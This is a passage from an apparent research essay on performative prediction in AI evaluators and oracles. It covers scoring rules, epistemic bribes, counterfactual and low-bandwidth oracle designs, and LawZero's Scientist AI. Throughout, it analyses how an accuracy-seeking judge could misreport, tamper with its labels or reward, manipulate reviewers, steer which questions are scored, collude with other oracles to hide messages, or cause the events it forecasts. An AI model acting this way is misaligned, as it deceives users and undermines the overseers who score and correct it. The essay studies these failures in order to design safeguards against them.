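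Weak influence therefore produces mild exaggeration. Suppose the chance of success is $0.525 + 0.25q$, so that the honest report is 0.7. The evaluator minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.8, which raises the chance to 0.725. This report overstates the chance by 7.5 percentage points but cuts the expected loss from 0.210 to 0.205. When the influence is linear with a slope above one half, as in the funding example, the formula gives the report with the highest expected loss, and the evaluator does best by reporting an extreme value.

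Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear influence. Across 948 runs, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. These toy cases can't show how much influence a real evaluator would have, but they suggest that the misreporting is often too large to ignore once the influence exists.

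Choosing a better scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the evaluator's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rule brings the best-scoring report as close to the truth as the designers want. But any such rule penalizes an error at some probabilities far more than the same error at others. Under the rule used in their proof, a model could learn to be more accurate near two thirds than near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on influence.

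Even a rule that guaranteed honesty would leave the evaluator with a choice when there are several fixed points. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money partly because of the prediction. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be honest, and their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An evaluator limited to these three reports would avoid 0.6, but it would have no reason to prefer 0.1, where the bank probably survives, to 0.9, where it probably fails.

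Changing the training procedure looks more promising than changing the score. As in the stop-gradient idea, the trainer can hold the chance fixed while adjusting the report to match it, then let the chance change in response to the new report, and repeat. In the funding example, a first report of 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.74, a report of 0.74 leads to 0.644, and the reports eventually settle at 0.5. LawZero pursues a related aim by never selecting its predictor for the effects of the predictor's answers.

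In the bank example, the same procedure settles at 0.1 if the first report is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above. The system isn't steering towards either outcome, which Oesterheld and colleagues count as a safety advantage. But the bank may still fail because of where training happened to start. The procedure also guarantees little about an evaluator that has already learned to plan around the effects of its answers.

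*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss. In the funding example, this might mean that two evaluators make forecasts, the company acts on their average, and each evaluator's score is the other's loss minus its own. The uncertainty term $f(1-f)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and neither gains by making the project more predictable. If both report 0.5 and one switches to 1, the average becomes 0.75 and the chance becomes 0.65. The evaluator that switched is off by 0.35 and the other by 0.15, so switching lowers its score.

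The remedy depends on the evaluators sharing influence. If the company listened only to the one that switched, the chance would rise to 0.80. That evaluator would be off by 0.20 and its rival by 0.30, so the false report would win. Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prediction markets, where prices end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

### Greaves's cases and the replies

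Philosophers met the same problem when they asked whether the pursuit of accuracy explains the rules of rational belief. In Greaves's case of Emily and the mind-reading children, if Emily's confidence that the child she can see is there is $y$, and she forecasts the other ten as well as she can, her expected total loss is $1 + 3y - 1.5y^2$. Lowering $y$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces this loss by only 0.015, but lowering it to 0, which means denying that the child is there, reduces it by 1.5.

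Greaves's case Leap resembles the bank example even more closely. Bob wants to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any level of confidence is honest. His expected loss at confidence $x$ is $x(1-x)$, so he is perfectly accurate only if he is certain that he will make it or certain that he will fall. Because both are equally accurate, accuracy gives him no reason to prefer making it.

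In Promotion, by contrast, Alice's insecure boss is less likely to promote her the more confident she is. If her confidence is $x$, her chance of promotion is $1-x$. Only a confidence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, and it also has the lowest expected loss, 0.25. So scoring a forecast that undermines itself need not reward dishonesty, but even the best forecaster may be no more accurate than a coin toss.

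Konek and Levinstein defend the accuracy theory in Bob's case by distinguishing beliefs from acts, as they do in Emily's. On their view, Bob should be content with any confidence he has when it is considered as a belief, but if he could choose his confidence as an act, he should choose 0 or 1.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, deny that Emily's bribe is a good deal. Greaves counts eleven propositions, but Emily's beliefs about the children also commit her to views on every combination of those propositions. One such combination is the claim that the visible child is there if and only if the first of the others comes out. When Emily takes the bribe, her confidence in this claim drops from 0.5 to 0, while its chance rises from 0.5 to 1. Across all the propositions about which of the eleven children are outside, she becomes completely wrong about half and slightly more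 than twice as inaccurate overall.

The reply works against Greaves's bribe, but Joyce and Weatherson concede that it may fail against smaller ones. In their example, a forecaster rightly has a confidence of 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another. If she moves the first to 0.91, the second becomes certain. The change raises her expected Brier loss by 0.0001 on the first proposition and lowers it by 0.25 on the second. Joyce and Weatherson leave open whether the accuracy theory can rule out accepting this offer, and say they have no interest in defending a theory on which people should be inaccurate now to cause greater accuracy later.

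An evaluator that chooses its reports for their effect on its score roughly follows the theory that Joyce and Weatherson decline to defend. It also answers only the questions its designers score. Joyce and Weatherson note that meteorologists often score each day's rain forecast separately. Suppose one forecaster expects a single storm, with a 75% chance of Wednesday and 25% of Thursday, and another expects no rain all week. If the storm comes on Thursday, the forecaster who expected a storm does worse, with a total loss of 1.125 compared with 1 for the other. Scoring combinations of days would fix this and make the largest bribes unattractive, but even eleven yes-or-no facts have 2,048 possible combinations.

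*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* gives a different account of what is wrong with Emily's choice. It compares her with someone who can use a device to replace a belief about fish with an expert's, which seems acceptable even if the change brings a few errors along with many truths. On this view, Emily is at fault because her new belief conflicts with what she sees, and its effect on the other children's behavior doesn't matter. That may be right about rational belief, but the effect on the children matters a great deal for the safety of an evaluator. If an evaluator can make its verdict more accurate by influencing what people do, seeking accuracy gives it a reason to interfere with them.

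An AI evaluator can also take the bribe more easily than Emily can. The children read Emily's mind, so she has to deceive herself to take it. Users see only what an evaluator reports, and its designers score only that, so it can believe that the child is there and report that she isn't.

### A more predictable world and easier questions

Evidence can't remove the uncertainty in some forecasts. Suppose a program will crash if two users happen to save a file in the same millisecond, and there is a 50% chance of this in the coming month. An evaluator could understand the program perfectly and still expect a loss of 0.25. If it can reach the company's servers, it could reduce that loss by triggering the crash itself, or by deleting the program so that it never crashes. Either would let it forecast the result with certainty, and a purely epistemic goal gives it no reason to choose the less harmful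 one.

An evaluator gains much less from controlling the fact when an inquiry can settle the question. The gain is at most its remaining expected loss, which was only about 0.003 after ten good tests in the earlier example. The incentive to change the facts is therefore greatest when the evaluator is forecasting events that depend on chance, especially if it can't leave the question open.

A long-run accuracy maximiser has this reason with every new forecast. If it must predict the crashes of a thousand such programs, its expected total loss is 250, and one change to the server they all run on might remove most of it. It would also gain if programmers wrote simpler programs or users followed stricter routines. These changes need not make anyone suffer, but the evaluator would be working towards a world that is easy to predict, whether or not it was good to live in.

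An evaluator can also improve its score by influencing which question it is scored on. Suppose a company asks for the chance that each of two designs will work, builds whichever gets the higher number, and scores only the forecast for that design. The evaluator believes A has a 60% chance and B a 5% chance. If it reports both honestly, the company builds A, and the evaluator's expected squared error is 0.24. If it reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the company builds B, and the expected squared error is 0.0475. The lie about A doesn't hurt its score because the company never builds A to test it.

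Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem under the name "decision markets". Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that proper scoring rules can give an expert a reason to mispredict in such cases. One proposed solution is for the company to choose partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but the company must then sometimes build a design it expects to fail.

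An evaluator that answers many questions may be able to improve its score without lying. Suppose half the programs it receives are easy, with an expected loss of 0.01, and half are hard, with an expected loss of 0.20, so its average loss is 0.105. If its designers reward a low average, it gains by discouraging people from submitting hard programs, perhaps by checking them slowly or recommending a simpler style of programming. Every verdict could be honest while the evaluator became useless for the programs that most needed checking. A verdict seeker has no such incentive if its designers fix the program and the question before it starts and count a missing verdict as a failure.

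### Being correct and being marked correct

An evaluator with exactly the goal $S(q,Y)$ gains nothing by changing its mark. A correct verdict satisfies that goal even if somebody wrongly marks it as a mistake. But an evaluator trained on marks may have learned the goal $S(q,M)$ instead, and we couldn't tell this from its correct verdicts. Such an evaluator would gain by changing a label or misleading the person who writes it.

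Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this ambiguity would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to interfere with its reward. Their agent learns from observation what its goal is. When it gets a large reward for doing something its designers like, it can suppose that the goal was either the thing they liked or the reward itself. No observation can refute the second idea, since the reward arrives either way. The agent then has a reason to control how the reward reaches it.

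Suppose a judge is certain that a program is correct. It assigns a 90% chance to its own goal being to match the fact and a 10% chance to its goal being to match the label, and 5% of labels are wrong. Its best report is 0.995, with an expected loss of about 0.005. If it can make sure that the label says "correct", it can report 1 and expect no loss. Tampering does not increase its loss if the goal was to match the fact, so the judge has a reason to tamper even though it is fairly sure that truth is what counts.

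However, the gain is so small that a risk of about 0.5% of being caught would cancel it, if being caught meant a loss of 1. The argument is more worrying for an evaluator that maximises long-run accuracy, because control of the marking would raise its score on every later question.

Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion depends on a few assumptions. They discuss several ways to avoid it, including making the agent short-sighted, having it imitate people, and making it averse to risk, but they have concerns about all of them. In an article in The Decoder, they concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Short-sightedness alone wouldn't protect the marking of a single verdict, because a judge that cares about only one question still cares about its mark on that question.

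*Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether training produces agents that want reward. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to get pizza would count if it preferred the reward signal to the pizza. The essay considers a common family of training methods that strengthen whatever behaviour came before a reward, and which can produce an agent that likes pizza and has no interest in the signal.

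This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every trained judge wants high marks. If a judge never had a chance to alter a label during training, that behaviour was never strengthened. It is a weaker reply to Cohen and colleagues, whose agent forms hypotheses about its goal and plans under uncertainty. Capable judges may come to do the same, however their training began. The essay's definition also doesn't require an agent to have any concept of reward. If a judge finds during training that editing the answer file raises its marks, the same methods will strengthen the editing. That is a strong reason to keep the labels and the marking program out of its reach from the start.

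Human marking is harder to protect, because a judge can influence a person without any access to files. Suppose a reviewer reads the judge's verdict before marking it, and decides that a difficult program is correct with probability $0.2 + 0.6q$. The arithmetic is the same as in the funding example, so the judge gets the best marks by claiming certainty in either direction, even though nothing it says can change whether the program is correct. If the reviewer decides before seeing the verdict, the judge loses this influence. But without the judge's findings, the reviewer will miss some faults that only a long search would reveal, and will then mark correct verdicts as wrong.

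## What designs for question-answering oracles showed

Oracle researchers looked for ways to reward a system for accurate answers without also rewarding it for influencing the people who read them. Their designs are the closest precedent for an evaluator that seeks only a correct verdict. Much of what they found also applies to verdicts, but they assumed a system that only answers questions.

### The sealed oracle of 2012

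*Thinking inside the box* assumed that an oracle sits in a sealed system and learns about the world from a read-only store of information. Because the oracle can't alter the store, only its answers reach the outside world. A judge of programs could work similarly, using a frozen copy of the code and its documentation instead of the live versions.

Sealing an oracle off from the world does not change its goal. The 2012 paper warned that an oracle whose goal is accuracy could have a reason to take resources and build a better version of itself, a step that also appears in Yudkowsky's argument about subgoals. The paper concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

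A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a reason to prefer oracles. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want an independent AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. This reasoning also favours truth-only evaluators, since a company and its critics may hope for opposite verdicts on a program and still agree on what it means for the program to be correct. The designer of a truth-only evaluator therefore has much less to specify than someone trying to give an evaluator good values. However, the paper notes that while it is easier to teach a system to behave safely by reinforcement learning than to write its goal out in full, it is harder to confirm what the system has learned.

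### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke began with a deliberately pessimistic model. Their oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, prefers release over any other result, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. With ordinary rewards, it would give that answer. Their counterfactual oracle has no reason to do so, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

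Someone asks the oracle to forecast a quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months, and it gives an answer $o$. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" event $E$ occurs. If it doesn't, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. If it does, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule $S$. The reward is

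$$R = I_E \cdot S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle's expected reward is therefore $P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$. It can't change $P(E)$, and a hidden answer can't affect $F$, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the forecast. An answer designed to persuade its readers earns nothing, because it has readers only when the reward is zero. In terms of influence diagrams, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* explains, the oracle has an incentive to influence the world only when it lacks the ability.

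To show a drawback of the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$. If the public sees it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its squared error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, because it was still predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecast.

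The set-up explains the size of the remaining error. Once the network knows the hidden profits exactly, each company makes 30% more than its public forecast. The squared error averages about 19 across the 26 companies, which means a typical miss of 4.4. To come true after publication, a forecast would have to be 1.75 times the hidden profit, or 10.5 for the company that would have made 6.

For the same companies, hiding the answers can also remove an incentive to inflate forecasts. Suppose the designers instead scored each public forecast $o$ by $2Fo - o^2$, one of the proper scoring rules in the paper, where $F$ is the company's actual profit. If the company would earn $h$ with the forecast hidden, it earns $F = 0.7h + 0.6o$ with the forecast public, and the score becomes $1.4ho + 0.2o^2$. This grows without limit as the forecast rises, so the oracle would do best to announce the largest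 profit it could express. With a hidden forecast, $F = h$ and the same rule gives the highest score at $o = h$. The actual network was far too simple to plan this, so the experiment illustrates the design's drawback but doesn't test its safety.

### Is it the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads its answer. People who ask a question and read the answer are not in that world, so if the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer does not describe their situation.

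The objection is a good one when an investor wants to know what a company will earn, but it is much weaker when the prediction is a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent what is predicted. If an evaluator gives a 70% chance that a server will crash, its users want that to be the chance if they do nothing, so that they can act to prevent the crash.

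Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle report a range that stays correct however people react to it. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle cannot choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. For a simple question about a probability, and under a mild assumption about people's reactions, one end of the range is the probability if the oracle declines to answer, and the other is the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. In the earlier funding example, the chance of success after a report of $q$ was $0.2 + 0.6q$. If the chance without any report were 0.35, the oracle would answer "35% to 50%". This is vaguer than a single number, and Heitzig notes that such ranges are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule. The idea therefore probably suits a predictor better than an evaluator that learns from its scores.

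Another option is to ask about each possible reaction separately. *Joint Scoring Rules* observes that a forecast affects the outcome only through how people react, so a forecast that takes the reaction as given can't influence the outcome it predicts. For example, an evaluator could give the chance of success at each of several budgets. But the company could score only the forecast for the budget it chose, so the evaluator would again have an incentive to steer that choice.

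### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The oracle picks from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe, perhaps just "yes" and "no". For example, it might pick which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week. It gets a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if second, and so on down to 0.

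This limits the damage an answer can do but doesn't make the answer honest. If investors buy whatever company the oracle names, it can name a weak one and still be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by choosing it.

The low-bandwidth oracle must also care only about its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. In evaluator terms, it must be a verdict seeker rather than a long-run accuracy maximiser.

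Whether training produces such a short-sighted system depends on the method. Wei Dai (2019) debates this with other researchers in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. One of them imagines a procedure that leaves a model alone after each success and scrambles it after each failure. This selects models that keep succeeding, which may include models that use one answer to make later questions easier. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts a model to do better on the current episode and does not obviously favour such models. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says in the discussion that most algorithms in use roughly converge to optimising reward within an episode. Another participant replies that far-sighted systems could still emerge if they are simpler or easier for training to find.

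### From answers to verdicts

An accept-or-reject verdict carries one bit of information, while a probability with three decimal places carries about ten. The companion paper treats the extra precision as a risk because it gives the system more room to hide a message, though it also leads to fewer follow-up questions.

A judge that backs each rejection with a failing input may send thousands of bits. That evidence stops the judge from inventing faults, but users don't have to read it. A separate program could run the input in a sandbox and report only whether the submitted program failed, so users would again receive only one bit.

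Keeping the input private may also be wise because accurate advice can help attackers as well as defenders. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose advice reaches both. In one of its games, a treasure lies in one of two places, and the players split it if both search the right one. The defender expects to get half of the treasure without advice and three quarters if only the defender learns where it is. If both players learn the location, the defender again expects half. Similarly, a true report of a security fault can be worse than useless, because programmers learn what to repair but attackers also learn what to exploit. Neither oracle design deals with this problem, since the harm comes from an accurate answer.

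The one-bit argument fails when verdicts serve as training rewards. A million accept-or-reject verdicts contain 125,000 bytes, about as much as a text of 20,000 words. Nobody reads them as a message, but they determine which behaviour training strengthens. Each verdict might look reasonable even though together they teach the new model a habit nobody wanted. To rule this out, the designers would have to check that every combination of a million verdicts was safe, which they can't do.

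Those verdicts also affect which programs the judge sees next. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a repeating cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then changes the data it faces. A judge used in training changes its own data quite directly, because its rewards shape the model that writes the programs it later assesses. A judge that maximises its long-run accuracy could therefore use its rewards to get programs that are easier to judge.

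The counterfactual design transfers better. Suppose a company hides a random 1% of its judge's verdicts and has an expert spend a day on each of those programs without seeing the verdict. The judge is rewarded only for those verdicts, and it can't increase its reward by persuading the expert or the users, because neither reads what it wrote in those cases.

For a settled fact, the design avoids the error from the company experiment. Whether a program solves a contest problem doesn't depend on who reads the verdict, so $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$ and the counterfactual answer is the correct one. Users also lose little in the hidden cases, because they can get the expert's finding later instead.

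The company should make the random draw after the judge has answered, because a system that can tell which answers will count may answer those differently. The companion paper recommends this for any test of an oracle. It also suggests testing about a thousand answers to estimate how trustworthy a system is. Ten are far too few, because a judge that is wrong 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all ten right. If 1% of verdicts are hidden, the company needs 100,000 verdicts to get a thousand checks.

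Rare rewards also weaken the judge's reason to investigate. In the earlier testing example, the first test reduced the expected loss by 0.120 and carried a penalty of 0.05, so it was worth running. If accuracy counts in only 1% of cases but the penalty applies to every test, the expected benefit falls to 0.0012 and the judge runs no tests. The designers can fix this by multiplying the accuracy reward by 100 or by applying the penalty only when they hide the verdict.

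Participants in the forum discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* also worry that a system with rare hidden cases would learn slowly because it would get very little feedback, and that the zero rewards it receives the rest of the time could mislead it. Others suggest skipping the training update when a case isn't hidden, and training the system beforehand on questions with known answers. These changes bring the design close to ordinary supervised learning. Wei Dai describes it as a version in which a random sample of cases supplies the training data and the system's answer can't influence the labels. For an AI judge, this amounts to a random audit by a marker who hasn't seen the verdict.

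A blind audit doesn't determine what goal the judge has learned. In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical system computes the score, so an oracle might find a way to interfere with the scoring. Wei Dai first replied that an oracle would have no reason to do this if its goal was to match its answer to the label rather than to get a good score, but then noticed that such an oracle could also get a match by changing the label. The designers would need what Wei Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to match the label while acting as though it couldn't influence the label.

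Success on settled facts is also weak evidence of how a judge will handle forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle could learn to predict either what will actually happen or what would happen without its prediction. Both kinds of oracle would give the same verdicts on contest programs, so a judge trained only on those programs could be either kind when asked to forecast next month's crashes.

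### Questions with no automatic check

Armstrong and O'Rourke's automated system can look up a share price. When Armstrong later ran a competition for good questions to put to an oracle, he reminded entrants that each question needed an automated way to check the answer. This requirement is hard to meet. A counterfactual oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors try the treatment when nobody has read the answer. To learn whether a program will run for a month without crashing, a company must run it in the hidden cases without the judge's warning. That may be acceptable for a photo-sharing app, but not for software that controls hospital equipment.

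Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle avoids these risks because it never actually hides an answer. The oracle picks its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer on the real screen. Since the real screen is never blank, the oracle has to use other evidence to infer what would happen if it were, such as occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. Designers also need a planning model they can edit separately, which they may not have if the judge is a single trained network.

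Some questions have no outcome to look up, such as whether a program does what its user intended. *Contest* (2019), Armstrong's post announcing the competition, describes a way to get advice on which of a million research projects to fund. A low-bandwidth oracle names one project, the funder supports it along with another chosen at random, and the oracle earns its reward if the funder thinks a year later that the oracle's choice did better. The funder's opinion can be entirely subjective. According to *Results of \$1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best entries for the counterfactual oracle were questions about what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

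An evaluator could in the same way predict the verdict a panel of experts would reach after a month of study. Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a similar system, which consults a person with a tiny probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. For OpenAI's code reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day, that would mean roughly one consultation a day. Christiano expects weaker systems to need more, since they have to learn the person's judgement from examples. The people consulted also need enough cases to stay in practice.

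This makes expensive judgement much cheaper, but it replaces the fact $Y$ with the panel's opinion $M$, including any mistakes the experts would make.

### Several judges at once

Combining answers can undo the safety of both designs. Suppose the designers trust any five-bit message but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could get five bits from one oracle and five from another. Each oracle would choose among 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this acceptable only if the designers can verify and reward one oracle's half before they run the other. Otherwise the oracles could cooperate to send a harmful message that neither could send alone, since both would gain from it. Teams of AI judges have the same problem when one judge picks out a suspicious function and another tests it, because the first judge's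 suspicion can't be scored until the test is over.

Hiding verdicts has a related weakness when the verdicts are forecasts. If a company hides one judge's forecast for a project and then asks a second judge, the hidden forecast is about a world in which people have read the second judge's forecast. If each judge's forecast has an independent 1% chance of being hidden, the company hides both in only one case in 10,000. It can restore the 1% chance by using a single random draw for both judges, provided it doesn't then consult another adviser.

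### Judges that must act

Both designs control how the system's answer can affect the world, and they assume that the system can't affect it in any other way. Holtman's oracle, for example, can only display text on a screen. An agentic judge can do more than answer questions, and Armstrong and O'Rourke leave such systems to later research.

Before it gives a verdict, an agentic judge takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Under the counterfactual design its expected reward becomes

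$$P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E, a_1, \dots, a_T].$$

Hiding the verdict $o$ stops it from affecting $F$, but doesn't undo actions the judge has already taken. If the judge can cause the server crash it has to forecast, it would still earn a reward for predicting that crash. Because the judge doesn't know which verdicts the company will hide, it has the same reason to interfere every time.

Restricting the verdict to one bit doesn't help either, because the judge also acts before giving it. The Qwen Team's judge of coding tasks took between 14 and 92 turns per case. Even if it could only choose from 32 approved tests at each turn, its choices would carry 70 to 460 bits, and a judge that writes its own code or search queries can express far more. The number of bits probably matters less than what the actions can affect. A judge can run almost any program in a sealed sandbox without lasting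 effects if its operators wipe the sandbox after each case, much as the companion paper recommends resetting an oracle after each question.

The read-only store from the 2012 proposal and resetting are therefore useful for agentic judges, at least when the evidence can be stored inside the box. A judge can use a frozen copy to decide whether a submitted program solves a contest problem, but not to check whether a live service is working.

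## Predictors that answer without seeking evidence

Some researchers would rather build an evaluator with no goal, not even that of reaching a correct verdict, than try to control the effects of a goal-directed system's answers. They think the risk arises as soon as a system chooses its steps for their effects, whatever effects it prefers.

### Tool AI and the reply of 2012

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool only summarises the calculation for its user. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone.

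Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that "show the user a plan" is a simple instruction only in English. A tool has to choose what to say, and one natural way to formalize that choice is to pick the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. The tool would then choose its words for their effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the forecast true and removes the disease at no cost.

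The reply applies to any system that chooses its answers based on their effects, including one whose only goal is accurate beliefs. It doesn't apply to a system whose data and prior determine its answers, if such a system can be built.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a predictor that answers without seeking evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it, a few months after *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026, gives the fullest account, though it mostly lists requirements for such a system and does not report on a finished one. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments committed C\$300 million to researchers and computing power for the next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s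 LawZero receives \$300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

The first step, which LawZero calls contextualisation, is to rewrite the training data so that it records who claimed what. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the internet filled with pages saying the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start to repeat the claim. As Fornasiere and colleagues explain, a model trained on contextualised data would only learn more about the people who say so.

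This suits a judge well, because much of what it sees is claims by the system it is judging. Suppose 60% of submitted programs are correct, and a coding agent writes "all tests pass" for 95% of its correct programs and 50% of its faulty ones. A judge that treats the sentence as a communication act would raise its probability that the program is correct from 0.60 to 0.74, while a judge that took the sentence as fact would raise it much further.

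The second step is to train a predictor, $Q$, which takes a statement $y$ and context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, obtained by updating a prior $P_0$, which favours simple causal explanations, on the fixed dataset $D_n$. The training objective $J$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P_n$, so $J(Q) = 0$ only when $Q = P_n$. Whenever someone in the data asserts a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why they said it. This is meant to teach the predictor about the world and not just about what people say. The paper assumes that true facts will usually explain the data best, since one fact can account for many people's statements, but it presents this as something to test.

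The third step is a restriction on training called consequence-invariance. No part of the training procedure may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also rules out the less obviously risky practice of training several predictors, releasing them and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because this might select a predictor that was good at making its forecasts come true. LawZero may add later events to a larger dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

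*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also defines the restriction mathematically, using relabellings that swap equally probable futures and leave the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of going up equals the published prediction, as long as that lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so every prediction in this range is honest. A predictor secretly aiming for 10 could predict 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Invariance forbids this pattern, because a predictor that predicts 3/4 at position 5 must predict 1/4 at position −5. But it allows a predictor to steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that target unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries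 the real world has, which the paper leaves open.

### A generator, an estimator and a guardrail

A predictor that only returns numbers can't think of a hypothesis. The fourth step adds a generator, which proposes explanations and lines of argument, while the predictor (which Fornasiere and colleagues call the estimator) says how probable each one is. For the shortest-route program, the generator might propose the statement $z$, "the program handles roads of length zero". If the estimator gives $z$ a probability of 0.8, and thinks the program 95% likely to be correct if $z$ is true and certain to be faulty otherwise, the answer is

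$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.76.$$

A direct answer of 0.90 would contradict this, and the training objective penalises such contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that without this consistency, a predictor's answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. The paper sets out to test whether current language models are already consistent in this way without special training.

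Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't have to be neutral, because a neutral estimator will give a misleading argument a low probability. They compare this to mathematical proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison works well for false arguments but less well for missing ones, since an estimator that isn't perfectly consistent could give a probability of 0.90 if the generator never mentions zero-length roads.

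The last step is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how likely a designated harm is if it releases the answer and how likely it is if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold $\alpha$ or more, the system returns "no prediction". LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the number. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 430.

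The guardrail takes consequences into account by design, so the whole system is not purely epistemic, even if the predictor inside it has no preferences. The guardrail can withhold a verdict but is never supposed to change one, so users are better off than they would be with a judge that distorts its reports. But the method assumes that withholding a verdict is the safe choice. If a hospital relies on the system to warn of faults in its software, a withheld warning can also do harm.

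### Published predictions as interventions

People act on published predictions, so the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* handles this by treating a published answer as an intervention, which means an event that somebody brings about from outside, and not as evidence. Normally, hearing that a good judge gave a program a 0.9 is a reason to think the program is correct. If an engineer simply sets the display to 0.9, the number says nothing about the program, though it may still change what users do next. In the paper's notation, the predictor answers questions of the form

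$$Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the published answer and "do" marks the intervention. The value $q$ may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. As Heitzig notes, the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its own reports.

In the funding example, the predictor would estimate the project's chance of success after each possible report $q$, without choosing between the reports. Surrounding code, called the scaffold, searches for a report that remains correct after publication, which here is 0.5. If none exists, it can search for the one with the smallest error.

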